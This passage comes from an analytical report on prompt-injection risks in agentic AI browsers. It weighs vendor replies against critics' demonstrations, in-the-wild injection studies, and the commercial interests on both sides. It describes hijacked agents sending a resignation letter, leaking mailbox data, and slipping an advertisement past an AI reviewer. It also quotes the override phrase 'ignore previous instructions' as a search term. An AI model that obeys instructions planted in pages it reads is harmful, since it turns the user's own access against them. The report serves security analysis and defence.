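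Stuckey's long-term goal was for users to trust the agent as they would their most competent and security-aware colleague. Willison objected that he would lend a friend his logged-in browser only because the friend would face social consequences for abusing it. An agent faces no such consequences, though the company behind it could. In the statement Willison quotes, Stuckey doesn't say who pays when an agent causes a loss.

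Stuckey also compared the situation to computer viruses in the early 2000s, when people had to learn to use their computers responsibly. Willison doubted that the average user ever learned. He thought phones had fared much better because they tightly restrict what software can do. If he is right, the virus analogy supports limiting what the agent can do rather than educating its users.

OpenAI's advice to users has a related weakness. It recommends specific requests over broad ones such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", but the user in its demonstration had asked only for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI also says its agents are designed to ask for confirmation before sending an email, but doesn't explain why this didn't stop the resignation letter.

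### Injections on the open web

Vendors also reply that the evidence consists of demonstrations rather than cases with actual victims. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that it was discovering new attack strategies before they appeared "in the wild". Google concluded in April 2026 that attackers had not yet used the published research at scale.

The reply describes the critics' main evidence accurately. Brave, LayerX, Zenity and the Washington researchers staged their own attacks, and so did some social media users. Fortune (2025) reported two days after Atlas launched that these users had got injections to work on it. One attack used buttons with a hidden action that copied text to the clipboard.

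Two studies have since looked for injections that other people had planted. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive for 3,963 telltale phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions". They reviewed the matches to exclude tutorials and news articles about the subject. This left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

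Website operators had planted about 81% of these injections on their own sites, and many were meant to detect AI bots or keep them from using the content. Most of the injections were not attempts at theft. The most common template was an instruction to return random numbers. Only 220 injections, on 127 pages, were in comments and other user posts, the route Brave used on Reddit.

The researchers also had 13 models summarise pages containing such text. Smaller models complied up to 8% of the time when they received the page as plain text. Compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input preserved the page's structure.

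At a rate of one page in 124,000, an agent that read 10,000 random pages a year would meet an injection about once every 12 years, and it would probably be harmless. This is useful evidence for the vendors because it suggests that the share of hostile pages on the public web was well below the one in 10,000 assumed in the worked example of hijack rates.

But agents don't read pages at random, and attackers can put text where agents are likely to find it. The archive also leaves out private inboxes and most social media, and Zenity's attacks arrived through emails, calendar invitations and a comment on X. A search for known phrases will miss unusual wording. It would also find nothing on Guardio's fake shop, because the shop contained no instructions to the agent.

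Google searched several monthly snapshots of the same archive, used Gemini to classify the matches, and had people check the results. It found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, and a page designed to trap AI readers by sending them an endless stream of text. A few injections were meant to steal data, and others to delete the files on a user's computer. Google thought the deletion example was unlikely to work, and found no significant use of the data-theft prompts that researchers had published in 2025.

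Google reports that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but it doesn't give the underlying counts, so the rise could represent only a few pages. Google makes a browser agent and benefits from the finding that the attacks were unsophisticated. However, it also forecasts, against its own interest, that attacks will grow in both scale and sophistication.

Security firms have found more serious attempts. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes ten that Forcepoint found on live pages, whose aims included financial fraud, destroying data and stealing the keys that give programs access to online services. Forcepoint's Mayur Sewani said the impact depends on the AI's privileges, and that a browser AI that can only summarise is "low-risk".

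According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, the security company Zscaler documented two campaigns. One posed as software documentation to run a payment scam, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service. Both first pushed their pages up the search results, which makes the one-in-124,000 figure less reassuring. Unit 42 reported in March 2026 that it had seen injections in its own monitoring data, including one meant to get an advertisement past an AI reviewer.

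People outside research labs have begun to plant hostile instructions for AI systems. Many of these attempts would work on any AI tool that reads web pages, not just a browser agent. Reports of the attempts don't show how many users of agentic browsers have lost anything.

### Why victims would be hard to count

Even if no victims were reported, it would be hard to tell whether there had been any. When a hijacked agent opens a mailbox, the request comes from the user's own browser with the user's own login, so the email provider's records look normal. The user may see only the summary they asked for. In Brave's attack on Fellou, the theft itself was a single visit to a web page. Someone whose data leaks this way might receive a convincing scam message months later and never connect it to the leak.

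Some harms are much harder to miss. A user would soon hear about a resignation letter, or about phishing messages sent to everyone in their contacts. They might still blame a stolen password, particularly if they didn't know an agent could do such things.

As a rough calculation, suppose each theft has a 1% chance that someone will notice it, trace it to the agent and report it publicly. The chance of no reports would be 0.99^100, or about 37%, after 100 thefts, and less than 1% after 500. The 1% is an assumption, and the calculation treats thefts as independent, though those in one campaign would probably come to light together. On these numbers, a lack of reports would be good evidence that there hadn't been thousands of thefts, but dozens could easily have gone unreported.

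It would also be weak evidence about the future. Google notes that attackers weigh costs against benefits, and a browser with few users offers them little. Chrome is a much larger target than Atlas was.

OpenAI says it looks for potential attacks across its products worldwide and can add the techniques it observes to its own testing. It doesn't say whether it has found any attacks on Atlas users, or how many. Regularly published counts of suspected and confirmed hijacks, with an explanation of how the company looked for them, would support the vendors' reply far better than a lack of news stories.

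### What the critics sell

Many of the critics profit from alarm about agentic browsers. Brave makes a competing browser with its own agent, and LayerX, SquareX and Guardio sell protection.

Investors and larger companies have valued that protection highly. Zscaler (2026) announced on 5 February that it had bought SquareX. Akamai (2026), a company that delivers and protects internet traffic, completed its purchase of LayerX in July for about $205 million. The price was more than three times investors' $62 million valuation of LayerX the year before, according to Globes' *Akamai buys Israeli browser security co LayerX* (2026), and about 20 times its expected recurring revenue for 2026.

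LayerX published ClaudeBleed, its attack on Claude in Chrome, one week before Akamai announced the deal. The companies had presumably been negotiating for longer than that, so the timing doesn't show that the finding raised the price. Still, a firm looking for customers or a buyer has an obvious reason to want its research in the news.

SiliconANGLE's *Guardio raises $40M at $1.1B valuation to enhance consumer cybersecurity* (2026) reported in September that Guardio had taken money from investors. Guardio had more than a million paying customers by then, according to CTech's *Assaf Rappaport invests in Guardio at $1.1 billion valuation* (2026).

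The commercial interest is clearest in how the findings are used. A paper on Akamai's website presents LayerX's attacks as "Akamai research" and says that organisations "must deploy inline monitoring", which is close to a description of LayerX's product. It also repeats LayerX's phishing figures for Atlas without supplying the missing details about the method.

However, these firms don't necessarily want companies to avoid agentic browsers. Globes describes LayerX's product as a way for employees to keep using the browsers they prefer, including Atlas and Comet. A company that blocked both would have less need for the product. Brave gains if people think Comet was built carelessly, but its posts argue that the weakness affects every agentic browser, including its own. The Akamai paper reports that hidden text on a page could also manipulate the output of Brave's Leo.

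### Whether disinterested critics found the same things

Critics without a competing product reached similar conclusions. Roesner and Kohlbrenner sell neither browsers nor browser security products, and their paper's advice to avoid agentic browsers is as strict as any security firm's. Willison sells neither and regularly uses AI agents for programming. When Atlas launched, he called the risks "insurmountably high" and said he wouldn't trust such products until security researchers had given them "a very thorough beating".

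The Washington study has a financial link to Microsoft, whose Edge browser it tested. Roesner and Kohlbrenner acknowledge gifts from the company, including a grant for "Customer Experience Innovation". Edge was not among the four products that met the conditions for data theft, but the researchers also reported that Copilot had unusually free access to other tabs. They described their test pages, so skeptical readers can repeat the tests.

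The vendors' own evidence is even harder to attribute to self-interest. Perplexity commissioned the audit that found ways to take Gmail data through Comet. OpenAI's attacking model produced the resignation letter. Opera and Mozilla confirmed flaws that Brave had reported, although Brave competes with both.

This agreement is good evidence that the attacks are real. It is much weaker evidence for the security firms' percentages, which often come from a single test on pages that nobody else has seen, or for their claims about which product is the worst. Firms also choose which browsers to attack and which results to publish, so Comet's frequent appearance in these reports may be partly due to the attention that attacks on it attract.

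The vendors also have commercial interests. Roesner told the University of Washington that companies were releasing these browsers "because they're under competitive pressure". Some vendors also sell browser security products. *10 Browser Security Vendors Making Moves In 2026* (Alspach, 2026) lists Google and Microsoft alongside Zscaler and CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike agreed in January to buy Seraphic Security for $420 million. Google offers an agent in Chrome and also sells companies a premium version of the browser with tools to stop employees from leaking data to AI services.
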